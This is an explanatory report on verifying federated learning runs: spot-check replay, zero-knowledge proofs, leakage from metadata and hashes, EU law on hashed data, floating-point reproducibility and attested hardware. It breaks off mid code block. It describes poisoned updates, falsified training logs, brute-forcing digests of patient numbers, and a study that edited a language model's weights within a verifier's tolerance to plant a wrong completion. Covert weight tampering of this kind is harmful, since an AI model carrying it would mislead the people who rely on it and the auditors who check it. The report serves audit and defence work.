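*PoCoFL* includes an experiment with 100 participants and images of handwritten digits. In two rounds, a fifth of the participants submitted a model that always answered "zero". After 100 rounds, the shared model was right 49.4% of the time when the aggregator enforced the rule, and 33.1% when it didn't. These runs applied the rule directly, without generating proofs.

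In separate timing tests, a participant took 80 seconds to prove the ordinary rule, and the aggregator checked the proof in less than a second. The rule for models that learn a series of tasks took 542 seconds to prove, and the rule for models that adapt to each site took 640 seconds. Both took about four seconds to check. The tests ran on a large server, and each proof covered only two to four images of 28 by 28 pixels. Four such images contain 3,136 pixels, while a single MRI scan can contain several million points, so the hospitals couldn't yet use these proofs on their full datasets.

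Simpler rules take less time to prove. A participant using a different technique took 2.5 seconds to encrypt its update and prove that it stayed within a size limit. The ACORN system lets participants prove such limits for masked updates, so it works with secure aggregation. A size limit restricts how much damage one update can do, but a participant can easily invent a small update without training.

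### What existing systems check

Rizzini and colleagues divide the integrity of a training run into seven claims. They examined 13 systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or protected hardware, counted how many address each claim, and estimated how easy each claim is to implement.

| Claim | What the evidence should show | Systems, out of 13 | Ease, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The update belongs to the dataset that the participant registered | 2 | 4 |
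| Training correctness | The agreed training procedure produced the update | 6 | 1 |
| Update admissibility | The update obeys agreed limits, such as a maximum size | 5 | 3 |
| Uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round, so nobody reused an old update | 1 | 5 |
| Admission set | The aggregator admitted exactly the updates that passed the checks | 2 | 4.5 |
| Aggregation | The aggregator combined the admitted updates by the agreed rule | 10 | 2 |
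| Non-equivocation | The aggregator showed everyone the same result | 3 | 5 |

Aggregation gets the most attention, probably because a weighted average is simple to express in equations. Proving the aggregation can still be slow. In one system with 32 participants, the aggregator needed 15 minutes per round for the image model ResNet18 and 55 minutes for the larger ResNet50.

Several neglected claims are easy to implement. A system can show uniqueness, for example, just by including the round number and the current model in whatever the participant proves. Researchers may have passed over such claims because they are less interesting to work on, but leaving one out can undermine the rest. A proof of correct training is weak evidence that an update reflects hospital B's patients unless data binding connects the proof to B's registered scans. And if nobody checks the aggregator, it can combine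 good updates incorrectly.

Researchers are still far from being able to check realistic training mathematically. Of the six systems that address training correctness, only two use zero-knowledge proofs. One trains a very simple statistical classifier, and the other trains a small neural network to identify irises from 75 examples, which takes 90,000 separate proofs. The remaining four, including ExclaveFL, depend on protected hardware. In practice, anyone who wants evidence about the training of a large model without replaying it still has to trust that hardware.

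### Hospital B under replay and proof

Suppose that in every round from 12 to 50, B logs the digest of its old, normalised scans, 3be87f10, but trains on the scans without normalisation. With 30 steps per round, that makes 1,170 false steps. An auditor who replays one of these steps on the scans that match the logged digest will get a different result from the one B recorded.

If the auditor replays 1% of B's steps, the chance of catching B is 26% in round 12 alone and 95% after ten rounds. By round 50, B's chance of escaping detection is less than one in 100,000. These chances of exposure are far above the 2.5% threshold, so B would no longer gain by lying. The replay would expose the technician's mistake just as quickly, because it uses the scans named in the log rather than the ones B trained on.

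B could instead log the true digest of the scans it trained on, 88c2d95e, and falsely state that they came from the normalisation program with the agreed settings. Every training step would then replay correctly, because B did train on those scans. Only the record of the preparation step would be false. If the auditor replayed that step with 1% probability in each round, as it does for other steps, B would have a 68% chance of escaping detection over all 39 rounds. The auditor should therefore replay the preparation every time, which takes little computing time because normalising 300 scans is far less work than training on them.

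A zero-knowledge proof of both preparation and training would stop either lie without an auditor seeing the scans, but the hospitals would have to wait weeks for the proofs. A rule in the style of *PoCoFL* might be a workable compromise. Its limit on errors isn't enough alone, because a model trained on unnormalised scans may do well on those same scans. The federation could also require every committed scan to have an average brightness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is what normalisation produces. To reduce the number of proofs needed, the aggregator could wait until B has committed to all its scans, then request proofs for a few chosen at random. With all 300 scans unnormalised, checking any one of them would expose B.

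## Whether the metadata is safe to share

To catch hospital B, the other hospitals or an auditor need metadata about its scans, such as their number, their digests and the settings B used to prepare them. Some items in a provenance record aren't sensitive, but others are sensitive in certain federations, and a few can reveal patient data. Federations share such metadata because they assume that leaving out the scans makes it safe.

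Metadata about public software is the safest to share. If the hospitals train with open-source code, anyone can already read it, so publishing the commit hash 4f0d92ab reveals only which version they chose. Similarly, publishing the digest of a public starting model reveals only which model they chose.

Whether the participant list is safe to share depends on who the participants are. Hospitals in a research project usually announce their participation. A bank may not want competitors to know that it is training a fraud model, and in a federation of volunteers, the entries on the list are individual people.

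Dataset sizes can be sensitive when they are small. If B reported three patients with a rare tumour, neighbours might recognise them. In the hospital network FL-Net, Süwer and colleagues have each hospital report any count below 100 as zero by default and round larger counts up. For a count *c*, the rounding step is

*m*(*c*) = 10^(⌊log₁₀ *c*⌋ − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. A count of 437 becomes 440, and 1,234 becomes 1,300. This makes it harder to isolate one patient by sending two almost identical queries and comparing the answers. A single patient can still show, though, because a rise from 300 to 301 moves the reported count from 300 to 310.

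Federated averaging needs exact counts, but the aggregator doesn't have to see each hospital's count. Under secure aggregation, every hospital can multiply its update by its count and mask both the result and the count, so the only count the aggregator learns is the total of 1,000 scans.

Timestamps can undo this precaution. On identical hardware, training on 300 scans takes about three times as long as training on 100, so the start and finish times reveal roughly how many scans B has. A reader can use hardware identifiers to recognise the same machine in two federations, and an attacker can use firmware versions to find out which known flaws the machine still has.

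### Digests of guessable data

An attacker can recover a guessable input from its digest by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match. Suppose B publishes the SHA-256 digest of each patient's ten-digit number so that hospital C can spot patients treated at both hospitals. At an assumed billion hashes a second, an attacker can try all 10¹⁰ possible numbers in ten seconds. If the last digit is a check digit, as in England's NHS numbers, one second is enough. The table applies the same rate to other inputs.

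| What B hashes | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| A patient count below 10,000 | 10⁴ | 0.00001 seconds |
| A settings file with ten options and four choices for each | about 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| A birth date in the past century, a sex and one of 1,000 diagnoses | 73 million | 0.07 seconds |
| A time on a known day, to the second, and a dataset size up to 100,000 | 8.6 billion | 9 seconds |
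| A ten-digit patient number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| A random 128-bit value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

The fourth row resembles the "data version" that Lo and colleagues put on a blockchain. Every participant can read it there, so the others could work out how much data each hospital has.

An outsider can't guess an MRI scan this way because the scan contains millions of points and a lot of random noise. Nobody can therefore reconstruct B's scans from the digest 3be87f10, but someone who already has a copy of the files can use the digest to confirm that B used them.

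Merkle trees don't protect guessable entries either. To prove that one entry belongs to a tree, a hospital normally reveals the digest of the neighbouring entry, and a reader can then check guesses about that neighbouring entry against the digest.

A digest of an update can reveal the training data to an attacker who knows the model, the program and the settings. The attacker can guess the data, run the training and compare digests. Guessing 300 scans this way is hopeless, but the attack may work if a phone trained on one short message. Each guess takes a training step instead of a single hash, which slows the search, but a short list of likely messages wouldn't take long to try.

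### What commitments cost

The usual remedy is for B to publish a commitment instead, hashing each record with a 128-bit random value that nobody can guess. Equal inputs then no longer give equal digests, because each hospital chooses its own random values. If B and C treated the same patient, they can't tell from the digests, and the patient's scans may count twice in training. One solution is to give the random values and patient numbers to an auditor, who checks the commitments and reports only how many patients the hospitals share.

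The hospitals could instead agree on one secret key and include it in every hash. Equal inputs would then give equal digests, and outsiders couldn't run the search. But B could still run it against C's patients. If anyone leaked the key, every digest in the log would become guessable.

A commitment made with a hash function stays secret only as long as the function is sound. Other schemes are perfectly hiding, which means that even unlimited computing power can't recover the data. A common one is the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number *x*, the hospital picks a random number *r* and publishes

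*C* = *g*ˣ · *h*ʳ,

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Every possible *x* fits *C* with some choice of *r*, so *C* alone gives no information about *x*. The weakness is on the other side. Someone who discovered which power of *g* equals *h* could open the commitment to a different *x*, so the parties have to generate the two numbers in a way that leaves nobody with this knowledge.

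### What changes and queries reveal

A series of digests shows when data changed, even if nobody can guess what the data contains. Suppose B publishes a digest of its tumour scans every day. The digest stays the same for two weeks, then changes the day after a local politician visits the MRI unit. Readers might conclude that the politician has a tumour and start a rumour, which could easily be false.

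Someone who holds an old version of the data can learn more. A former employee with last month's patient table could append each plausible new row in turn, hash the result, and compare that hash with the new digest. SHA-256 processes a file from start to end, so the employee would need to hash the old part only once.

Hospital B can hide changes by making a new commitment with a new random value every round, whether or not the data changed. But this also hides unexpected changes from the other hospitals, including the kind that would have exposed the technician's mistake in round 12 if the log had been accurate. An auditor with the random values could still detect these changes. B could also add patients in large batches on agreed dates. Those changes would reveal little about any one patient, and a change on any other date would stand out.

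A membership query asks whether the committed data contains a particular record. Rizzini and colleagues list proofs of inclusion and exclusion among the main uses of verifiable federated learning, for instance to show that a model didn't use the records of patients who withdrew consent. A zero-knowledge proof can answer the query and reveal nothing else, but the answer itself may be sensitive. If the dataset contains only tumour patients, a "yes" reveals that person's diagnosis. B can safely answer patients who ask about themselves, or an auditor with a list of withdrawn consents, but not an employer or an insurer.

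Simpler proofs leak more information. One way to prove that a record is absent is to sort the entries and show the two it would fall between. If the entries are patient numbers, each proof reveals two other patients' numbers, and someone who makes enough queries could eventually collect the whole list.

### Tracing a fault under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, which is what an investigator wants to know. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, part of its guide to federated learning, recommends secure aggregation where the aggregator shouldn't see individual updates, but also recommends monitoring update statistics to find harmful updates. An aggregator that receives only masked numbers can't compute those statistics for each hospital. The guide acknowledges that secure aggregation doesn't solve the problem of poisoned updates. Its minimum audit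 log would show that A, B and C all took part in round 12, but that record alone wouldn't identify which of them sent a poisoned update.

When masks hide the updates, the transcript may contain only commitments to them, as Rizzini and colleagues note. An investigator can still trace a fault if the right people can remove the masks later. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C added the masks 5, −8 and 3 to their contributions. Participants commonly derive such masks in pairs, from secrets that each pair shares. Suppose A and B share the number 6, A and C share −1, and B and C share −2. The first hospital in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it:

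- A's mask is 6 + (−1) = 5
- B's mask is −6 + (−2) = −8
- C's mask is 1 + 2 = 3.

B sends −7.88 and signs it. If the model later fails, an auditor can ask A and C for the numbers they share with B, calculate that B's mask was −8, and recover B's contribution, 0.12. The auditor still can't separate A's contribution from C's. Each pair can commit to its shared number before the round so that A can't frame B by reporting a false one. Real protocols use additional masks, so the auditor would need more than these two numbers.

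Pedersen commitments allow an earlier check. If the hospitals commit to 2, 12 and 30 hundredths, anyone can multiply the three commitments to get a commitment to the total:

*g*² · *g*¹² · *g*³⁰ · *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃) = *g*⁴⁴ · *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃).

Given the sum of the random numbers, the aggregator can check this against the total it received, 0.44. If they don't match, at least one hospital committed to something other than what it sent, though the check doesn't show which.

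A larger federation can run secure aggregation in groups. Suppose 100 participants form ten groups of ten, and one participant's faulty updates visibly distort its group's total. The first round leaves nine innocent suspects. If the groups are reshuffled at random before each later round, each of the nine has a 1 in 11 chance of landing with the faulty participant again. On average, fewer than one innocent suspect remains after two rounds and fewer than 0.1 after three. Smaller groups narrow the search faster but hide each update among fewer others. With only three hospitals, secure aggregation gives little privacy, because A and C can find B's contribution by subtracting their own from the total.

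Pseudonyms protect participants' identities but not their updates. In Lo and colleagues' system, participants appear under blockchain addresses, and the software counts the uploads from each address. Anyone who links an address to its owner once can therefore follow that participant through the whole run. A new pseudonym every round would prevent this, but readers could no longer check whether some participants were taking part far more often than others, though an auditor with the list of names still could. Pseudonyms would do little for the three hospitals if the log included dataset sizes, since everyone knows that C has 600 scans.

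Lo and colleagues also encrypt each local model's digest before publishing it, and the participant gives the key to the aggregator. Everyone can see that an entry exists, but only someone with the key can read it. A participant could give the key to an auditor too, but the other parties would have to trust the auditor's report because they couldn't repeat the check.

### European law on hashed data

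The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* explains that whether a person is identifiable depends on which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A ten-second search easily meets that test, so the plain digest of a patient number is almost certainly personal data for anyone who can look up whose number it is.

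The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS) warned in *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019) that hashing sometimes carries a high risk of identification. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises their advice as protecting the data or the digest with a secret key, or adding a constant or random value before hashing. It also notes that the risk grows with the amount of personal information linked to the digest.

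The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, issued its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in draft in April 2025 and in final form in July 2026. According to the guidelines, a digest of personal data is still personal data, even if it is computed with a secret key or random value. A digest computed without either generally offers too little protection for a public blockchain. Public keys and event logs can also be personal data if someone could use them to identify a person. The EDPB prefers ledgers with restricted membership and advises keeping the data elsewhere, with only a pointer, commitment or keyed digest on the ledger. A federation can't excuse itself by saying that its ledger makes deletion technically impossible.

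In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU made the status of pseudonymised data depend more on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without having told the commenters that it would. The Court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But it held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the comments. The Board could, so it had to tell them about the transfer even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

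The ruling concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the same reasoning to the GDPR. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute can do with them. A company that works on the hospital's behalf gets no separate assessment, so the data is personal for the company whenever it is personal for the hospital. For published information, the assessment has to consider what skilled readers, such as investigative journalists, could do with it.

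For the three hospitals, a commitment to a patient's record is therefore personal data for hospital B, which holds the random value, and for an aggregator that B has hired. It may be anonymous for an independent reader of the log, but B should still tell its patients who will receive such commitments. A single digest over all 300 scans is a less certain case because it doesn't single out any patient.

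The EDPB adopted both documents on the same day, and the blockchain guidance makes no exception for readers who lack the random value. A cautious federation would treat every digest of patient data as personal data. The details of the draft anonymisation guidelines may change, since the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

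The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this in October 2026. They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the existing definition still applies.

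Patients' right to have their data erased is a reason for B to commit to each of its 300 scans separately. B can then delete one scan and its random value, and auditors can still check the other 299. If B made a single commitment to all 300, deleting one scan would leave auditors unable to check that commitment again. The EDPB accepts that a perfectly hiding commitment is useless once the data and its random value are gone, so the deleted scan's entry can stay in the log, but auditors can no longer check anything that depended on that scan.

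### A rule for each item

The rules below assume that outsiders can read the log. "Auditor only" includes whoever checks attestation tokens for the federation.

| Item | Rule | Exception or further step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-model digest, code commit, container image digest | Publish | Keep identifiers of private software within the federation |
| Checkpoint digest | Publish | None |
| Signed configuration | Publish | Commit if the settings are a trade secret |
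| Preprocessing-code digest | Publish | None |
| Preprocessing-settings digest | Publish, so that others can spot changes | Commit if the settings describe patients |
| Prepared-data digest | Commit to each scan separately | Give the random values to an auditor on request |
| Digest of a patient number or short record | Commit | Let an auditor compare records between hospitals |
| Dataset handle | Publish a neutral name | Auditor only if the name reveals a diagnosis or a trial |
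| Dataset size | Auditor only | Publish the federation's total |
| Update digest | Commit | Publish the digest of a masked update |
| Participant list | Publish if the participants are institutions and agree | Use pseudonyms for people, and give the names to an auditor |
| Round number | Publish | None |
| Exact timestamps | Auditor only | Publish the date if readers need it |
| Library, driver and firmware versions | Auditor only | Publish versions that the whole federation has agreed on |
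| Attestation token | Auditor only | Publish whether it passed the check |
| Masks and random values | Auditor only, during an investigation | Delete them when the data they protect is erased |

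## Whether an outsider can rebuild the model from its record

An outsider who doubts the tumour model's record could try to check it by repeating the training. With access to the scans, they would start from the model with the digest 9b41c7e2, repeat all 50 rounds with the recorded code and settings, and compare the final digest with the published one.

The rebuilt model's digest would probably differ from the original's, even if every entry in the record were true. Guo and colleagues note that retraining a model from the same code and data may produce a different model, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time. Records also tend to leave out settings that affect the result, often because nobody realised they mattered.

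### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

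The same thing can happen when an aggregator adds updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C contribute 0.0204, 0.0803 and 0.300 to one weight, and the aggregator rounds to three significant digits after each addition. If C's update arrives last, the aggregator adds A and B to get 0.101, then adds C to get 0.401. If A's update arrives last, the aggregator adds B and C to get 0.380, then adds A to get 0.400. Real systems keep more digits, but a change in the last digit of one weight still changes the model's digest. Two runs can therefore end with different digests even if no one cheats, because a slow connection at one hospital can change the order in which updates arrive.

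In *BlazeFL*, Azuma and Nishio (2026) trained an image classifier ten times with Flower, simulating 100 participants on one machine and using the same random seed (the starting value for a program's random choices) each time. The runs agreed exactly until the first aggregation, after which the models' outputs differed by about 0.000001. The differences grew, and by the fifth round the runs' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points. The likely cause is that Flower added updates in the order participants finished. Azuma and Nishio's own framework processes updates in a fixed order and gives each participant a separate stream of random numbers. Its ten runs had identical digests in every round, but Azuma and Nishio don't claim that two different machines would agree.

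A federation can also use a fixed order with almost no extra work, for example by always adding A, then B, then C. Order usually doesn't matter under secure aggregation, because most protocols add whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Software versions also need to stay the same. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) describes federated experiments in which Flower's simulator reinstalled its software for each run, and library versions changed between runs until the researchers pinned them.

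### Differences between machines

Each hospital's training involves far more additions than the aggregation does. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part in parallel and then combines the results. The split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the software.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of two NVIDIA GPUs producing different results from the same inputs. The sum of the term-by-term products of the lists (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) is 0.002. The A100 gives 0.0020, but the L40S gives 0.

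*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Some programs round once when they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different types of chip.

These differences can matter to patients. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can have about the same overall accuracy yet make very different predictions. Two honestly trained tumour models could therefore disagree about the same scan. Even a finished model can behave differently on different machines. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which differences in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation changed the accuracy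 of a language model with 7 billion weights by up to nine percentage points.

The three hospitals' record lists the library and driver versions, but not the GPU models, the random seeds or the order in which the aggregator added the updates. An auditor would have to ask for these or guess them.

### Rebuilding compressed models

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often published information is enough to rebuild a file exactly. They studied quantisation, which compresses a trained model by storing its weights with fewer bits, often four instead of 16. Quantisation is a much simpler calculation than training. It matters for signed models because a publisher may sign the original weights while users run a compressed version that someone else made.

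In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that offered files in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. Two had no model file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed:

- the original weights
- the version of the compression program
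- any calibration data, which are statistics about which weights matter most
- the environment in which someone compiled the program, such as the compiler and its settings.

None of the 198 repositories had recorded everything, which was almost inevitable because the file format has no field for the compilation environment. The original weights and calibration data were retrievable for 148 repositories when weights in the declared base model's repository counted, but for only 111 when the repository itself had to contain the original weights.

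Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all belonging to one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the information on each model's page, they could rebuild one file. They added two settings that the pages left out: how many bits to use for each table of weights, and whether the compression program rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. With these, they rebuilt seven of the eight files on an x86 processor, the usual type in servers, and five on an Arm processor.

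In two of the three failures on Arm, the weights were equal, and the digests differed only because the program had stored blocks of zeros differently. The third file failed on both processors. It came from an older version of the program, which adapts to the machine that compiles it, and none of the six environments tested gave the right result.

Liu and Tsai also recalculated one model's calibration data from the same text, and none of the 186 sets of values matched the originals exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.005%, but this was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. A record therefore has to identify the calculated data, not just the text.

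The trial was small and didn't involve training. Still, if one undisclosed compiler setting can prevent an exact match in a short calculation, a record of 50 rounds at three hospitals probably has more such gaps.

### Undeclared dependencies

Some records have gaps because developers don't know everything their programs read. Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing data pipelines, divides the work into stages such as preparation, training and evaluation. Developers declare which files and settings each stage uses. DVC reruns only the stages whose declared inputs have changed and reuses the other results. If a developer forgets to declare a file, DVC can keep using an outdated result after that file changes.

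Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, examined 714 public DVC pipelines in October 2026. They worked out which stages DVC would have rerun after each of 38,083 saved changes, then analysed the code to see which other files the stages used.

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But after 3.3% of the changes, it would have reused at least one result whose code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. In the latest versions, 54% of the stages that ran Python programs used at least one undeclared code file. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 random cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of those 36, the change had plausibly altered the result.

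Evaluation results were the most likely to be outdated, which is a problem because people use them to decide whether a model is good enough. Cook County, Illinois, publishes the pipeline that estimates home values for its property tax assessments. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line in the program that measures how fair the estimates are. The pipeline didn't declare this program as an input, so DVC would have kept the old fairness results. The maintainers declared the missing programs that August, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found no outdated results in the next 141 changes.

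Signatures would not have caught these errors. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a checker for signed records, and it accepted all 1,237 changes that left outdated results in use, because each record correctly matched the declared inputs. Automatically declaring every code file that a stage imports cut the share of affected changes from 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of stage runs.

They also tried to rerun stages in 40 cases, twice with the old version and then once with the new one. The two old runs finished and matched in only three cases, and in one of these the new version gave a different output. In four others, the two old runs gave different outputs. Most of the rest failed because of missing files or packages, or other errors. Many public pipelines are course or personal projects, so hospital pipelines may rerun more reliably.

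An undeclared dependency could even make hospital B look at fault when its update was sound. Suppose B's pipeline doesn't declare the imaging settings file as a dependency, so it keeps reusing the old, correctly normalised scans after the technician switches normalisation off. If B's log records the digest of the current settings file, d47a08c6, an auditor who follows the record will prepare unnormalised scans and fail to reproduce B's update.

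### Making honest runs agree exactly

A federation can fix the whole environment so that honest runs produce bit-for-bit identical results. Any mismatch then shows that something departed from the record. Fixing the environment adds little overhead when everyone uses identical machines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large language model, reports repeatable training calculations with minimal overhead. Hospitals that bought their computers separately need results to match across different hardware, which adds more overhead.

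Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or a CPU and get exactly the same result. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order, fixes the rounding rules and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with optimised software. They also published the full training dataset, which the hospitals could not do.

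Two months later, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower overhead in *CertiSum*. Their method avoids rounding until the sum is complete, so the order of addition makes no difference and doesn't have to be fixed. This is practical because products in their 4-bit number format have so few digits that ordinary hardware can usually add them without rounding. In one test, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results were short enough to fit whatever the order. The software uses quick checks to find results that might have been rounded and recalculates those exactly.

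In a 200-step test of the method on a language model with 8 billion weights, the weights and optimiser state matched exactly on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Without the method, the training error differed between the two by up to 13% on web text and 20% on program code.

| Approach | Where results agree | Extra cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Repeated runs on the same set-up | Minimal | No evidence of agreement across types of hardware |
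| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the training time | Too slow for most large models |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, in different numbers | 12% to 77% more time per step | Requires a particular 4-bit format |
| Badash and colleagues | A known type of NVIDIA GPU and an ordinary processor that imitates it | Almost none for the trainer | Covers only matrix multiplication |

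The slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because Donaghy and colleagues measured theirs against fast 16-bit training, while Rhyner and colleagues measured theirs against an inexact version of their own 4-bit system. Both teams trained language models, so the hospitals might need exact versions of other operations for their image model. But exact training across different hardware no longer has to take several times as long.

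Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add, then wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This approach suits hospitals that can't change their training software. The record only has to identify the GPU, but the auditor still needs another way to reproduce the rest of the training.

### Accepting small differences

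The alternative is to let each hospital use its normal software and accept results that are close enough. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAO* that this suits neural networks because small rounding differences rarely change their answers. Their system checks the result of each operation against a limit and adds 0.3% to the running time of an 8-billion-weight language model.

Choosing the limit is difficult. A limit based on the mathematical worst case never rejects an honest result, but Yao and colleagues found such limits 100 to 1,000 times looser than the differences they measured between real GPUs. They then attacked their own system by altering intermediate results within the permitted range. Up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model succeeded under the worst-case limits, and none succeeded under limits based on the measurements. These tests covered finished models in use, whereas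 small alterations during training can add up over thousands of steps.

An auditor can stop honest rounding differences from building up by starting each replay from a recorded checkpoint. A dishonest trainer could still make a small alteration at every step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) deals with this by measuring the deviation at random steps that the trainer can't predict. Checking a tenth of the steps limits the total deviation that can pass as rounding, with a 5% chance that the limit fails. But the limit applies only to the size of the alterations, and a small alteration can have a large effect.

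Liu and Tsai demonstrated this on a compressed language model with 1.5 billion weights. A rule loose enough to accept differences between their test environments that were not caused by tampering would also accept about two million small, random edits. They then edited only the weights linked to one chosen word. The model began to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", although every edit stayed within the rule's limits. This kind of attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

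Like spot checks, comparing results within a tolerance catches most accidents and skipped work, but a federation that fears sabotage has a much stronger reason to require exact agreement, despite the extra work.

### What a mismatch shows about hospital B

Suppose an auditor replays B's training in round 12 from the model e20f6b7d and the scans 3be87f10, and the resulting update doesn't match the digest a6f35d92. This isn't evidence against B unless B and the auditor both used software that guarantees exact agreement, because a different GPU alone could explain the mismatch. The digest also can't show whether the two updates differ slightly or completely, so the auditor needs B's actual update to compare them.

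The auditor can then use earlier rounds for comparison. If replays of rounds 1 to 11 differ from B's updates by about one part in a million, and the replay of round 12 differs by 10%, rounding is not a plausible explanation. The recorded scans, program and settings almost certainly didn't produce the round 12 update. The auditor could test the suspected cause by repeating the round with normalisation switched off. A close match would identify the fault, but it wouldn't show whether B's staff knew about it.

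If the replay of round 12 differs by only one part in a million, B very probably trained on the recorded scans. The auditor still can't rule out a small, deliberate alteration to the update.

The preparation step, where B's fault began, is much easier to check exactly. But calculating a scan's average brightness means adding millions of numbers, so two computers that both run the step correctly may still get slightly different normalised values. Rounding the values afterwards doesn't solve this. If two runs differ by 0.0000001 at each point and both round to three decimal places, about one point in 10,000 will round differently. In a scan with five million points, about 500 will differ, so the digests won't match.

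But scanners normally store brightness as whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly in any order. The hospitals could calculate the totals that way and fix the order of the few remaining operations, such as a division and a square root. Badash and colleagues note that the usual standard for computer arithmetic specifies the exact result of each individual operation. Every hospital would get the same bytes from the same scans, whatever computer it used. If an auditor reran this preparation on B's original scans with the agreed settings and got a different digest from the one in B's log, rounding could not explain the difference.

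## Whether to trust hardware that a participant controls

Attested hardware can stop hospital B from entering a false digest in its log, but B owns and houses the server, and its staff can open it at any time. In many federations, the evidence about a participant likewise comes from a machine in that participant's own server room.

In September and October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers showed they could obtain genuine attestation keys and produce tokens that passed verification. Anyone with such a key can put any measurement in a token, so an approved digest in a token no longer shows that the approved software ran.

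The chip makers don't regard this as a defect. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption is not designed to protect against such attacks, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to list them in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025) when researchers extended their work to newer processors. AMD, the other main maker of server processors, gives the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for planning no fix for another physical attack. The security writer Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

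A federation has to plan around what the manufacturers promise, and those promises don't cover an attacker in hospital B's position. Schneier describes the broader protection that many buyers expect, because they use protected machines to avoid having to trust whoever runs them.

### Isolation, measurement and custody

In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual separates three assurances that people often merge:

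- **Isolation:** other software on the machine can't read or change the protected computation.
- **Measurement:** the machine loaded a particular program.
- **Custody:** a known party has physical control of the machine and protects it from tampering.

A standard token covers measurement. It also gives evidence of isolation, because the signature comes from a genuine chip and the token can show whether debugging is off. It contains no evidence of custody. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing tokens certify what code is running but not where. A token from a machine in Google's cloud used to look the same as one from a basement server running Google's published firmware.

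Custody of the key matters most when the token comes from the party under suspicion. If B can extract the key from its own server, the token's evidence about isolation and measurement is worthless too.

### Endorsing and revoking machines

An operator can supply the missing evidence by signing a statement about a specific machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a format for this. The three work at Intel, and their July 2026 text is still a draft. It relies on an identifier that Intel's processors include in their attestation evidence. An endorsement for a rented server might contain:

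```
PLATFORM OWNERSHIP ENDORSEMENT
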